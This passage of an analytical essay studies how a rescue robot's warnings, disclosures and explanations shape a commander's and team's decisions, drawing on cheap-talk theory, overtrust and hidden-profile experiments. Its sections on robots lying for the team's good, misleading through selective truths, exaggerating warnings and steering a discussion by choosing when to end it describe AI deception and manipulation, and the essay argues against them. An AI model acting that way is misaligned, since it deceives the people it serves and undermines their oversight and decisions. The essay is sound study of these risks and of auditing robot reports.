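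The theory assumes that the speaker chooses each message for its own advantage. An engineer can remove that choice by programming the robot to transmit every reading unaltered, but the commander then needs a reason to believe that the engineer did so. Penalties for false claims, or the prospect of working together again, can also keep a biased speaker honest. The theory also assumes that the listener knows about the bias, and a commander who doesn't may believe a false warning. Talking may not help even when the robot and the commander share interests, because if the commander has decided to ignore every warning, the robot gains nothing by making its warnings accurate.

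### When extra warnings make a warning worthless

The commander may not know what the robot's makers want, but she may be able to find out how often it warns. Suppose it passes on every warning from the sensor and also gives a warning in a fraction *r* of the cases in which the sensor is quiet, regardless of the ceiling's true condition. The sensor warns in 26 operations out of 100, and A would hold in 8 of them. It is quiet in the other 74, and A would hold in 72 of those. After a warning from the robot, the probability that A will hold is therefore

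(0.08 + 0.72*r*) / (0.26 + 0.74*r*).

B is the better corridor only if this is below two thirds, so *r* must be below about 0.41.

| Warnings when the sensor is quiet | Chance that A holds after a warning | Expected rescues in A after a warning | Expected rescues if the team follows every warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31% | 0.92 | 2.68 |
| 20% | 55% | 1.65 | 2.54 |
| 41% | 67% | 2.00 | 2.40 |
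| 60% | 73% | 2.18 | 2.27 |
| 100% | 80% | 2.40 | 2.00 |

Above 41%, a warning no longer justifies leaving A, and a team that follows every warning does worse than one without a sensor. The sensor works exactly as specified in every row, so the commander can't judge how much weight to give the robot's warnings from the sensor's published error rates alone. She also needs to know how the robot decides when to warn. Unless the robot always warns, its silence remains useful, because A still has a 97% chance of holding when there is no warning.

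### Facts that the robot can show

In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Paul Milgrom considered a seller who can hide facts about a product but cannot fake them, because buyers can verify what the seller claims. Buyers who know this assume that a seller who says nothing is hiding something unfavorable, so sellers tend to disclose what they know.

Suppose the robot's operator wants to show that it can work in dangerous buildings, so the robot favours corridor A. It can send the commander pictures of the ceiling but cannot alter them. If the ceiling is sound, it sends the picture, so the commander should suspect cracks if no picture arrives. A robot that has found only slight cracks is then better off showing them, because without a picture she would suspect worse ones. The same reasoning applies to slightly larger cracks, and so on, until only a robot that has found the worst possible ceiling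 has nothing to gain by sending a picture. The commander can then infer from a missing picture that the ceiling is in that state.

This process stops early if the robot might have no picture to send. Suppose the camera works with probability *w* and smoke blocks it the rest of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, a picture reveals for certain whether A will hold, and the robot sends only the pictures that favour A. If no picture arrives, the probability that A will hold is

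0.8(1 − *w*) / (0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.2).

This is below two thirds only if *w* is above one half. If the camera usually works, the commander should respond to silence by choosing B. If it usually fails, she should still choose A, and the robot can conceal a failing ceiling by staying silent, because smoke could also explain the silence.

Disclosure can also fail if sending a picture takes too long, if the robot can alter pictures, or if the commander doesn't think to ask why none has arrived. And if the robot has taken fifty pictures, it can send the one most favorable to its case.

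### Commands, claims and reasons

People do not always treat unverifiable claims as the theory of cheap talk would suggest. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) compared a robot that gave commands with one that claimed to know best. In an online task, participants watched videos of a robot and clicked buttons to help it carry a table out of a room. The robot needed to face the door so its forward sensor could detect the exit. Participants did not know this, and the table's starting position encouraged them to turn the table the other way. If they and the robot chose different directions, the table did not move.

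The robot estimated how willing each person was to adapt and could give way to someone who kept insisting. In one version it never spoke. In another, it could tell the person which way to turn the table, and in a third it could say that it thought it knew the best way of doing the task. The 151 participants responded as follows:

| What the robot could do | Participants who adopted its plan |
|---|---|
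| Act without speaking | 60% |
| Claim to know the best way | 79% |
| Give a command | 100% |

Commands worked significantly better than either alternative, and participants trusted the commanding robot about as much as the silent one. With the silent robot, 60% of participants adapted, compared with 79% when the robot made its claim, but the difference was not statistically significant. Several participants doubted the claim, and one complained that the robot thought it knew better than humans. When Nikolaidis and colleagues made the claim more assertive by dropping the words "I think", 90% adapted, but this was not a significant improvement either.

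The result does not show that commands work better than reasons, because the robot never gave its actual reason, which was that it could not see the door when facing the other way. It only claimed to know better, and participants could not check this. Nikolaidis and colleagues contrast their result with a driving study in which messages such as "There is an obstacle ahead" improved performance and drivers could see the obstacle for themselves. They suggest testing more informative statements and showing people why a plan is best instead of telling them.

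The 100% figure should also worry a commander. Participants who obeyed the command had no evidence about the door, and they might well have obeyed a wrong command. They also gave up only a preference about how to turn a table, whereas the commander has three casualties to consider.

### Following a robot that has failed

In an emergency, people may follow a robot even after they have seen it make mistakes. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, had a robot lead participants to a conference room, supposedly to fill in a survey and read an article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. For some participants, it went to the wrong room first or travelled in circles. While participants were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial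 smoke and set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in through.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had watched it perform poorly a few minutes earlier. The researchers also tried other kinds of failure in smaller tests. In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette said that of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left through the marked exit. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), some participants followed the robot's directions even after an experimenter told them it had broken down, or when it pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

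Robinette and his colleagues suggested that the robot had become an authority figure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016) lists less alarming explanations that they also considered. Participants may have felt that they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. Most were students, who may trust technology more than other people do. Avoiding the way they came in may also have been sensible, since it was full of smoke. The experiment therefore shows that participants had a strong tendency to follow the robot, but not how much of this was misplaced trust.

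Later work found a much weaker tendency in other conditions. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, used a simulated office on a computer screen. A robot led each participant to a meeting room by an obviously roundabout route. When an emergency began, an animated crowd ran to the left while the robot pointed to the right. Without any message from the robot, about 78% of participants followed the crowd and 12% followed the robot. Another 238 people then received one of four messages:

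| The robot's message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| An invitation to follow it | 22% |
| The invitation, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The invitation, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The invitation, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Only the last two messages produced significantly more followers than no message, so the evidence that an empty explanation such as "because I am a robot" works is weak. The most persuasive message claimed that the robot knew the closest exit, but the two exits were equally far away, so participants who believed it had no better reason to follow the robot than the others did. Participants could not check the claim, and nearly half acted on it although they had just seen the robot lose its way. A longer message explaining how the robot knew about the exits was no more persuasive, and people who received it took about seven seconds longer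 to leave.

Real smoke may explain some of the difference between the two experiments. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that danger may make people more likely to trust a faulty robot, partly because they can shift responsibility to it. The crowd may also have mattered, since nobody in the smoke-filled building was running the other way. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) knew of only one evacuation experiment outside his own laboratory that had tested a physical robot with people, and only about 12% of them followed the robot. He warns that results from simulations may not hold in a real emergency. His group has since turned to virtual reality because physical experiments are hard to run and make realistic. In *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner (2024) still concludes that people tend to trust robots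 too much.

The corridor team differs from all these participants because the rescuers have training and the commander is outside, away from the smoke. The risk of over-trust is probably greater for the rescuers, who would see the robot turn towards B and have seconds to decide whether to follow. The commander has a little more time to ask questions, though no experiment here has tested a commander.

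### Lying for the team's good

A robot that people tend to believe could improve the team's performance by telling them something false. *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019) points out that model reconciliation could do this with a small change. The method normally explains the robot's plan using only facts that the robot believes. Without this restriction, it could choose a falsehood that made the plan look best in fewer words than a true explanation would need.

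In one example, rubble has blocked several passages after an earthquake, and a rescuer asks why a teammate is taking a roundabout route. A true explanation would have to mention every pile of rubble. The teammate could instead say that a particular door is blocked, which is false but explains the route at once. In another scenario, someone who wants to search an unexplored area reports that it is already clear, so that their teammate will search elsewhere. In a third, someone without the key to a door blocks their teammate's path so that the teammate has to unlock the door.

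Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people recruited online whether such behaviour was acceptable. One group imagined deceiving a human teammate, another judged a robot that deceived a human, and the third imagined deceiving a robot. Opinions split into two camps. Participants objected no more to a robot deceiving a human than to one human deceiving another, but were more willing to deceive a robot. About 60% of the third group accepted the lie about the door. When participants learned that the teammate would probably find out from a replay of the operation, support for that lie fell, except in the third group.

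These answers show what people found acceptable in imagined scenes in which they were told that the lie would help the team. A real robot would have to know that it would help, and its private information is rarely enough to establish that. Suppose that after a warning, the corridor robot falsely reports that A has already collapsed. If no second crew is coming, the lie gains nothing, because the commander would have chosen B anyway. If a second crew is on its way to B, the lie makes her give up on A as well, and her team rescues nobody. Lying does no better than leaving A silently, because both prevent her from using what she knows.

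The false report that the area had been searched is risky for a similar reason. If the person who made it is injured before searching the area, the rest of the team has no reason to look there.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare these cases with medicine, where doctors long defended hiding bad news from patients whose condition might worsen. Both doctors and patients now support this practice less. They also mention *Chester v Afshar* (2004), in which a surgeon lost because he had not mentioned a 1–2% risk of paralysis. The patient did not have to prove that she would have refused the operation. A robot's lie to its commander is even harder to defend than a doctor's lie to a patient, because the commander makes the decision and answers for it.

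Repeated lies also damage later communication. Chakraborti and Kambhampati cite the philosopher Sissela Bok's idea of cumulative harm, using the example of placebos, which stop working once patients learn that doctors prescribe them. In the corridor, each well-meant false warning raises the share of false warnings towards the 41% at which a warning no longer justifies changing route. A robot may exaggerate because the commander often dismisses true warnings, but if she discovers the exaggeration, she has good reason to dismiss more warnings.

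The argument for lying is strongest when the robot can send only a few words and knows everything relevant to the decision. Even then, the team could often agree on a short code beforehand. If everyone knows that "blocked" means "not worth entering", the robot can say "blocked" when a ceiling is weak without deceiving anyone.

### Misleading with the truth

One might object that banning lies achieves little, because a robot can mislead people just as badly by choosing which truths to tell. Suppose it has two strain sensors with equal error rates and independent errors, and one gives a warning while the other is quiet. A warning is nine times as likely if A will fail as if it will hold, and the reverse is true of a quiet reading. The two readings cancel out, so A still has an 80% chance of holding and is worth 2.4 expected rescues.

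If the robot reports only the warning, the commander will put the chance at 31% and choose B, which has 2 expected rescues. The report is true, but the team loses 0.4 expected rescues, as many as it would lose if a false report led her to the same choice. The objection is therefore right about the harm that selective truth can do in a single case.

Lying can still be worse than leaving out a fact. If the commander asks whether any other sensor disagreed, a robot that never lies must tell her about the one that did or refuse to answer. If the robot were willing to lie, asking would not help her. A ban on lies therefore protects her as long as she knows what to ask. She may not, so the robot also needs a rule about omissions. It can't report everything it has observed, but it should not leave out a fact that it knows would reverse the choice its message supports.

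A true explanation raises a different problem if the robot did not use it in its planning. Chakraborti and Kambhampati also asked participants about telling the teammate that two parts of the building are not connected on the upper side of the map. This was accurate and explained the route, but whoever planned the route had not reasoned that way. Only 15% of participants with a human teammate objected. As with other stated reasons that the robot did not act on, the mismatch matters mainly if the teammate will use the explanation to predict what the robot does next.

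### The commander's moral agency

A commander who depends on information she cannot check may have a more basic complaint. Hew (2017) argues in *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency* that a command system can undermine her moral agency, her capacity to deserve praise or blame for what she does. He holds that to have this capacity she must work with what the information means, instead of manipulating symbols by rote, and must be able to ascertain that the symbols represent the truth.

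The first condition comes from John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers messages in Chinese by following an English rulebook, without understanding the messages or his replies. Hew compares him to a commander who responds to marks on a screen according to fixed rules. The second condition applies even if the commander understands what she reads. She depends on devices such as radar, which infer that an object exists and display a symbol for it. A video camera lets her see roughly what she would see if she were there. A strain warning from the corridor is more like the radar symbol, while a picture of a crack is more like the video.

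Hew illustrates the danger with the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's identification system reported a code that Iranian military aircraft used. A plausible but unconfirmed explanation is that the system was still pointing at an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft, and picked up the code from a different plane. The display placed the code beside the airliner's symbol, so the airliner looked to the crew like an approaching military aircraft.

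A second confusion involved a tracking number. The airliner was first numbered 4474, but the system later renumbered it and gave 4474 to an aircraft far away. When the captain asked what 4474 was doing, a crew member seems to have typed in the number and found the distant aircraft, which was descending, instead of the airliner. The corridor commander could make the same kind of mistake if she asked about "the second beam" and the robot counted from the other end.

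Hew's second condition requires the commander to be able to validate that the sensor works and that people are using it in a way they have good reason to think gives correct results, for instance because of earlier trials in similar weather. She does not have to confirm each reading. A commander in the corridor could meet this condition by checking the robot's self-test and knowing that engineers had tested the sensor in dust, even though she could not measure the strain herself.

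Even so, it seems too strong to conclude that a commander who can't do this loses her moral agency. Hew compares his condition with Aristotle's view that people may deserve pardon for what they do out of ignorance, but a commander who knows that she can't check the screen differs from one who doesn't realise that it may be wrong. The commander who knows this can still decide how much to rely on the warning, ask for a picture or hold the team at the entrance, and she can deserve praise or blame for that decision. People also act on reports from human colleagues that they can't verify, and we don't usually think that this alone relieves them of responsibility.

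A better conclusion is that she is answerable for less when she cannot check the information. If the sensor had a hidden fault, she isn't to blame for the fault, but she may be to blame for sending people into danger without asking about the sensor's record. The designers who gave her no way to check it may share the blame. Hew suggests responsibility could pass to those who designed, built or authorised the system, but he knows of no established procedure for dividing it among them.

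### Ways to make reliance safer

The commander needs raw evidence most when she can interpret it herself, as with a picture of a crack. If the robot chooses the picture, she should also be able to direct the camera to the parts of the ceiling that the picture leaves out.

When the commander can't interpret the evidence, such as a strain value in unfamiliar units, she needs error rates for the robot's warnings as well as its sensor, since a robot with a good sensor can still give far too many warnings. The rates should also apply to the present conditions. If the robot has only been tested in clean air, it should tell her so when the corridor is full of dust. Robinette told R&D World that robots need to recognise when people should not trust them and communicate this. But the commander can't check a robot's statement about its own error rate either, so the figure should come from test records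 that somebody else keeps.

A second, independent sensor provides a check during the operation. If it has the same error rates as the first and also warns, the chance that A will hold falls from 31% to about 5%. If it doesn't warn, the chance returns to 80%, and the order to take A should stand. The second sensor should report directly to the commander so that the robot can't withhold a reading. The check works only if the two sensors make different mistakes. If dust causes false alarms in both, the second warning is much weaker evidence.

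A later audit can show the next commander how far to rely on the robot, although it comes too late to help the team already at the entrance. After most warnings the team goes to B, so nobody may ever learn whether A would have held. An auditor can still compare the robot's warnings with the sensor's stored readings and find any warnings the robot invented. Even counting the warnings can reveal a problem. Over 20 operations, an honest robot in the corridor example should warn about 5 times, while one at the 41% threshold would warn about 11 times. The readings must be stored where the robot cannot alter them to match its warnings.

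## How one informed robot changes a group's deliberation

An audit can help the commander decide how far to rely on the robot, but she may not be the only person weighing its warning. The two rescuers who will be under the ceiling hear it over the same radio. Before the warning, all three favour corridor A because they know the same odds. If the team discusses the choice, the robot starts out disagreeing with all of them.

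Psychologists have studied similar groups since Garold Stasser and William Titus published *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student body president. Most groups chose the best candidate when every member had all the information, but most chose someone else when each member saw only some of that candidate's merits, even though the members together still had every fact they needed. Information divided this way is called a hidden profile. In *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012), Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined the results of 65 studies and found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information.

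### Three causes of failure

*How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) describes three causes from an earlier theory of group decisions.

Group members often arrive with a preference based on their own part of the information. They then negotiate over their preferences, for instance by voting, instead of pooling what they know. If their preferences agree, they settle quickly and leave much of their information unshared. The people in the corridor team all prefer A, so they could decide before the robot finishes its report.

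Groups also mention and repeat shared facts more often than unshared ones. This is partly a matter of chance. Suppose each of four members mentions any given fact they know with probability 0.4. A fact that all four know then comes up with probability 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.87, compared with 0.4 for a fact that only one knows.

Finally, people discount a fact that nobody else can confirm. When a rescuer says that three casualties are in A, the others nod because they know it too, but none of them can confirm the robot's report of the strain.

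### The robot as sole informant

In most hidden-profile experiments, every member has something new to contribute. Each hears facts that count against their own favourite, so several people can begin to doubt at once. In the corridor, only the robot knows the decisive fact, which is the strain. Asking the rescuers what they know won't reveal it, and the robot begins as the only team member with a reason to doubt A.

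The corridor team's task is easier in other ways. A typical group has to assemble the answer from dozens of small facts, while this team needs only one. People in a discussion often can't tell which of their facts the others already know, but the robot's designers know that only the robot receives the sensor's data. They can program it to report every warning, which addresses the risk that a warning is never mentioned. But they can't make the rescuers repeat the warning, and they can't give anyone a way to confirm it.

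If the commander has heard about the second crew on its way to B, the robot is no longer the only one with a fact that the others need.

### Three votes, one piece of evidence

Suppose the team votes. The three people choose A, the robot chooses B, and A wins. If the people vote this way after every warning, the team always takes A, and the sensor never affects the decision.

A majority can be persuasive because agreement is often good evidence. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters judge independently and are each right more than half the time, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter. For example, if three people independently judged whether the ceiling would hold, and each was right 80% of the time, the majority would be right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896).

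The corridor votes are not independent, because all three people base their belief that A will hold on the same estimate. They are all right 80% of the time and otherwise all wrong, so their three votes carry no more information than one. The robot has already used that information, since its own figure of 31% after a warning starts from the same estimate.

The result of a vote doesn't reveal whether the voters share their evidence. Suppose that a person who inspects the ceiling by eye judges it sound in 70% of the cases where it will hold and in 30% of those where it will fail. A favourable inspection then multiplies the odds that A will hold by 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33. After a warning, those odds are 4 to 9, and A is the better corridor only if they are above 2 to 1. If the inspections and the sensor make their mistakes independently, the figures after a warning are:

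| Evidence behind the three votes for A | Chance that A holds | Expected rescues in A | Better corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the estimate everyone knows | 31% | 0.92 | B |
| One inspection that all three rely on | 51% | 1.53 | B |
| Two independent inspections | 71% | 2.12 | A |
| Three independent inspections | 85% | 2.55 | A |

The vote is three to one in every row, so the commander learns very little by counting the rescuers and should ask them why they prefer A. If both are relying on one photograph, B is still better. If each has inspected the ceiling and decided separately, they may have good grounds to overrule the sensor. Real inspections usually fall between these cases, since people look at the same ceiling in the same bad light and use the same rules of thumb.

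The same mistake can also give the robot's warning too much weight. Suppose the robot convinces both rescuers, and each of them radios that A is failing. The commander has now heard three warnings, but the rescuers are only repeating the robot, so the chance that A holds is still 31%. Three equally reliable, independent warnings would reduce it to about 0.5%. The difference matters if she also knows that a second crew will reach the casualties in B, because she might abandon A as hopeless when it is still worth 0.92 expected rescues.

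### An AI that knows everything and one that knows its share

Zercher and colleagues tested what happens when one member of a hidden-profile team is a chatbot. They had 215 people, nearly all of them students, play members of airline committees choosing a pilot from four candidates. Each candidate had ten attributes, such as being able to concentrate for long periods or being a know-all. The best candidate, Gamma, had seven good attributes and three bad; the others each had four good and six bad.

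Everyone knew 16 of the 40 attributes, including all the good points of the weaker candidates and all the bad points of Gamma. The other 24 were divided equally among three information profiles. Participants had ten minutes to memorise their own profile and up to 30 minutes to talk face to face. Each person earned a bonus if the team chose Gamma.

The 81 teams were of three types. In 25, three people worked without an AI. In another 28, three people could consult a chatbot called Alex, which ran on GPT-3.5 and had all 40 attributes. In the remaining 28, two people worked with a version of Alex that had only the third profile. The experimenters introduced Alex as part of the team but did not disclose how much information it had.

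| Measure | Three people | Three people and an AI with all the facts | Two people and an AI with its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that chose Gamma | 7 of 25 (28%) | 19 of 28 (68%) | 8 of 28 (29%) |
| Shared facts that came up | 58% | 82% | 86% |
| Unshared facts that came up | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Teams that followed the AI's recommendation | | 79% | 41% |
| Average trust in the AI (1 to 5) | | 3.47 | 3.21 |

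Random guessing would have given a 25% success rate, so the human teams gained almost nothing from talking. The AI with all the facts more than doubled their success rate. The AI with only its share of the facts led teams to discuss far more unshared facts than the human teams did, but those teams chose no better.

Early preferences explain much of this. Of the seven human teams that chose Gamma, six had at least one member who preferred Gamma before the discussion. The same was true of all eight successful teams whose AI had only its share of the facts. Among teams whose AI had all the facts, early support for Gamma was not significantly linked to the right decision. Only teams with this version of Alex regularly chose a candidate that nobody had favoured beforehand.

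The teams whose AI had only its share of the facts questioned its answers more than twice as often as the other teams, asked for its advice nearly three times as often and made it repeat its information more. They also discussed the facts that only the AI had more intensively than facts that only one person had. This attention did not help them. Among teams that got the AI's full list, 18 of 22 chose Gamma when the AI had all the facts, compared with 5 of 22 when it had only its share.

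Zercher and colleagues suggest that teams mistrusted this version of Alex because nobody could confirm what it alone knew. In the recordings, people were often more surprised by an unshared fact from Alex than by one from a teammate, and responded by scrutinising everything Alex had provided. Participants in both AI conditions also saw Alex more as a tool than as a team member, which may have made an unexpected fact look like a malfunction.

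But the experiment cannot show that the mistrust was a mistake. The AI with only its share of the information recommended a weaker candidate by design, so teams were right to reject its advice. Their mistake was failing to use its facts, which were all accurate. The bad advice may also have caused some of the mistrust. These teams also had only two people while the others had three, which weakens the comparison. The difference in trust was small, about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

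The corridor robot resembles both versions of Alex. If the commander has no private information, the robot knows everything the people know plus the strain reading, so its recommendation to take B is the best anyone could make. In that respect it is like the AI with all the facts. But that AI had no facts of its own, so at least one person on the team could recognise each item it listed. Nobody in the corridor team can confirm the strain reading, which is the decisive fact, so the 68% success rate may be too high for this robot.

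If the commander knows about the second crew, the robot is more like the AI that has only its share of the information, and its fact is accurate but its recommendation is wrong. The robot usually can't tell which of these positions it is in, so it should give the fact first, because the commander can still use it after taking the second crew into account.

If an AI did know everything, the question would be why the group should deliberate at all. When Alex had all 40 attributes, it recommended Gamma, yet nearly a third of the teams chose someone else. Because counting attributes is enough to find the right answer in a task like this, the teams would have done better to follow Alex without discussion. A rescue team can seldom know that its robot has all the relevant information.

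### Who speaks up after consulting a machine

Unlike chatbots, many machines only display their information, so a person has to bring it into the discussion. In *Human-AI teaming*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) studied this with 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses at a Swiss teaching hospital. The 45 teams of four each treated a lifelike mannequin simulating a life-threatening condition, such as septic shock or a heart attack. The AI was a ventilator that continuously adjusted breathing support using data about oxygen levels, lung mechanics and muscle activity. All participants had worked with it for at least six months.

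Observers coded 9,850 events from video recordings. They noted each time someone got information from the ventilator or from a colleague, and checked what happened immediately afterwards. Speaking up meant contradicting what someone was saying or doing. A *z* value above 1.96 means that one type of event followed another significantly more often than by chance, and a value below −1.96 means significantly less often.

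| What happened | Better-performing teams | Other teams |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the ventilator, then spoke up | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Consulted the ventilator, then proposed a new hypothesis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Asked a colleague, then spoke up | −2.06 | −1.92 |
| Asked a colleague, then proposed a new hypothesis | −2.68 | −3.03 |

The better teams differed from the others in what they did after consulting the ventilator, but they did not consult it significantly more often. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to voice a doubt when it comes from a machine, because they are less afraid of embarrassment or of seeming disloyal to a colleague. The researchers also worry that staff could come to hide behind the technology and stop voicing doubts of their own.

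Bienefeld and colleagues observed teams without assigning them to conditions, so speaking up after consulting the ventilator may not be why the better teams did better. Skilled staff may both treat patients well and recognise when a reading contradicts the plan. The researchers also did not directly test whether the pattern was stronger in one group of teams than in the other. A significant result in only one group is weaker evidence of a difference than it appears from the table.

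Still, a ventilator is more like the corridor robot than a chatbot is, because it is a physical device that takes its own measurements. The study suggests that rescuers can help when the robot's message gets lost in radio traffic. A rescuer who has heard it can stop the team and tell the commander that the strain is high. She is then more likely to consider the warning, but the rescuer should say that the figure comes from the robot, because repeating the warning doesn't make it more likely to be true.

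### Facilitators that do not know the answer

An AI can also help a group use the information its members already have, without adding any. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, distinguish process interventions, such as keeping time or drawing out quiet members, from content interventions, which contribute facts, interpretations or recommendations. They tested process interventions on 281 groups of five people, who discussed by text chat which of three fictional cities should host a sporting event.

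If each advantage counted as +1 and each drawback as −1, the full set of facts gave Eldoron a score of 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each member's own facts favoured Myloria, giving it 3 and Eldoron 1 or 2. The groups had ten minutes. Some had no help, some saw a message at the start encouraging everyone to share what they knew, and some had a facilitator, either a sixth participant or the language model GPT-4o. The facilitators had no facts about the cities.

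The model posted a message every 90 seconds and often addressed people by name to ask for their contribution. Groups with the model brought up 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help. In 61% of them, every member added at least one new fact, compared with 39% of the groups without help. Their decisions did not improve:

| Type of help | Groups that chose Eldoron | Groups that would have chosen it by adding up the facts they mentioned |
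|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 60% |
| Message at the start | 21% | 48% |
| Human facilitator | 30% | 47% |
| Language model | 23% | 63% |

The differences between the types of help were not statistically significant in either column. The difference between the columns is more striking, because in every condition many more groups mentioned enough to identify the best city than chose it. Their choices were also more closely related to what they had said about Myloria, the early favourite, than about Eldoron. Mentioning the facts was therefore not enough to ensure that a group chose the best city. Similarly, a robot that reports the strain once and hears "received" cannot assume that the team has taken it into account.

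Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had more success in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. In their experiment, 138 groups of three people tried to pick which of three candidates for a university post had the most "exceptional" ratings. Each person knew six of each candidate's ten attributes, including four that everyone knew.

After each new message, GPT-5 scored how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, to encourage someone quiet, or to play devil's advocate by raising an alternative. It intervened only if one of these scores was above 70 out of 100. In some groups, everyone saw its messages, while in others it wrote to each member privately. It did not have the candidates' ratings.

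All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without a facilitator (32.6%). They did so in 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) with the shared facilitator, and in the same number with private ones. Groups with the shared facilitator also disclosed more of the private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7 without a facilitator. The average with private facilitators was 1.9, not significantly higher than without one, so the improvement in decisions can't be due to disclosure alone.

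Part of the improvement may have come from the facilitator helping groups to agree. A decision counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and the odds that a group would vote unanimously, whichever candidate they chose, were more than four times as high with a facilitator. If only two of the three members chose the best candidate, the group would have counted as a failure.

The experiments differ in too many ways to show why only one of the facilitators improved decisions. Córdova and colleagues used a newer model, smaller groups, a clear rule for comparing candidates and a devil's advocate. Their participants also began with information that pointed to different candidates, so nobody faced a united majority. In the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, where the facilitator did not improve decisions, everyone's information favoured the same wrong city. That result is more relevant to the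 corridor team, because all three people start out leaning towards A.

Encouraging quiet members to speak could even be counterproductive in the corridor. If the rescuers have no private information, they will mainly repeat the reasons for A. Asking the commander whether she has heard anything new about B is much more useful, because her answer could change the decision.

### Can the robot both inform and chair?

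The facilitators in both experiments were neutral because they had no facts of their own and no grounds for preferring an option. The corridor robot has the strain reading, so it cannot be neutral in that way. If it also ran the discussion, it could decide who spoke, how to summarise what they said and when to stop. If it favoured B, it could give a summary in which every statement was true but which dwelt on the strain and mentioned the second crew only in passing. The people might also take its argument for B as an impartial account of the discussion.

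An AI that takes charge may also harm a team in other ways. Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Room or Lead the Room*, gave teams an autonomous GPT-4 teammate and found that it often became a dominant but socially detached facilitator. A related study, *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (2026) by Nia Nixon and colleagues, compared 16 teams of two undergraduates and an AI with 17 teams of three undergraduates. The teams discussed a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue by text chat for 18 minutes. The consultant Scott Graffius describes the study in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (2026). The AI talked the most but contributed the least new information. The students who worked with it responded less to each other, reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status, and felt less valued the more it dominated.

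Graffius points out that the AI was a single talkative character running on a small model, and that the teams with an AI had one person fewer, which could change how people talk. The study didn't vary how much the AI talked, so its dominance may not have caused the students' reactions. He also notes that the study had no strong measure of how good the decisions were. The findings are therefore a reason to be careful about how much an AI talks, but they don't show that a talkative AI leads to worse choices.

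If the effect is real, rescuers in the corridor may stop responding to each other and fail to pass on that a beam has shifted. But unlike the AI in that study, the robot has a great deal of new information and can convey it in one sentence.

None of these experiments tested a chair that also had the decisive fact. There is still a reasonable case for giving the robot part of the chair's job. The robot knows no one else has its reading, so it is well placed to make sure the team discusses it. It can also ask the commander what she knows about B, even though her answer may overturn its recommendation.

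The robot could also keep a record that traces each claim to its source. If two rescuers and the robot all say that A is failing, the record would show one sensor reading and two people repeating it. If three people say that A is sound, it would show whether any of them has inspected the ceiling. The team would then be less likely to mistake agreement for evidence. The people should be able to correct the record, since the robot could wrongly label an independent observation as a repetition.

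The robot should not decide when the discussion ends, because a chair that wants B can stop as soon as the team leans towards B and keep asking questions while the team leans towards A. The commander can end the discussion, since she is already responsible for the decision. But if she strongly prefers A, she can bias the discussion in the same way, so the robot should be able to ask her once more whether she has taken the strain into account.

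### What does not carry over from chatbots to robots

The argument about shared evidence applies to any team, whether its members are humans or machines. The experimental results are harder to apply to robots, because all the AIs in these studies took part through text on a screen, except the ventilator, which didn't talk.

A chatbot can influence a group only through what it writes. The corridor robot can also halt, block the entrance or turn towards B, and the rescuers may respond to its movements before anyone discusses the strain. The experiments on emergency evacuation suggest that some people will simply follow the robot. Zercher and colleagues think that a voice or a body might make people more likely to treat an AI as a team member, but they did not test this.

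Text also gives people more time. Members of a chat group can scroll back to a fact they missed, and two of them can type at once. On a shared radio channel, a robot that talks for 20 seconds keeps everyone else silent for that long, and a rescuer who missed a figure has to ask for it again. A summary every 90 seconds could therefore be dangerous during a search, even if it could be useful in a chat about cities.

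A robot's words could also spread through the team. Riedl (2024) argues that group members who use the same names for things can more easily focus on the same things, and that an AI's wording can enter this shared language. If the robot calls corridor A "unstable" and the rescuers adopt the word, they will coordinate more easily, but they may forget that the label came from a single reading with a substantial chance of being a false alarm.

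Most of the experiments gave people accurate facts and a problem with a right answer. Zercher and colleagues told their participants that the information was reliable, so doubting an individual fact could only hurt them. If the information came from a fallible strain sensor, the same amount of questioning could be good practice.

The groups also had no one in command. Their members were mostly students or online volunteers who decided together, and in the hiring experiment the decision had to be unanimous. In a team with a commander, the robot needs to convince only her, because she can act on a warning that both rescuers doubt or dismiss one that they both believe.

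## Judgment calls and when the exchange should stop

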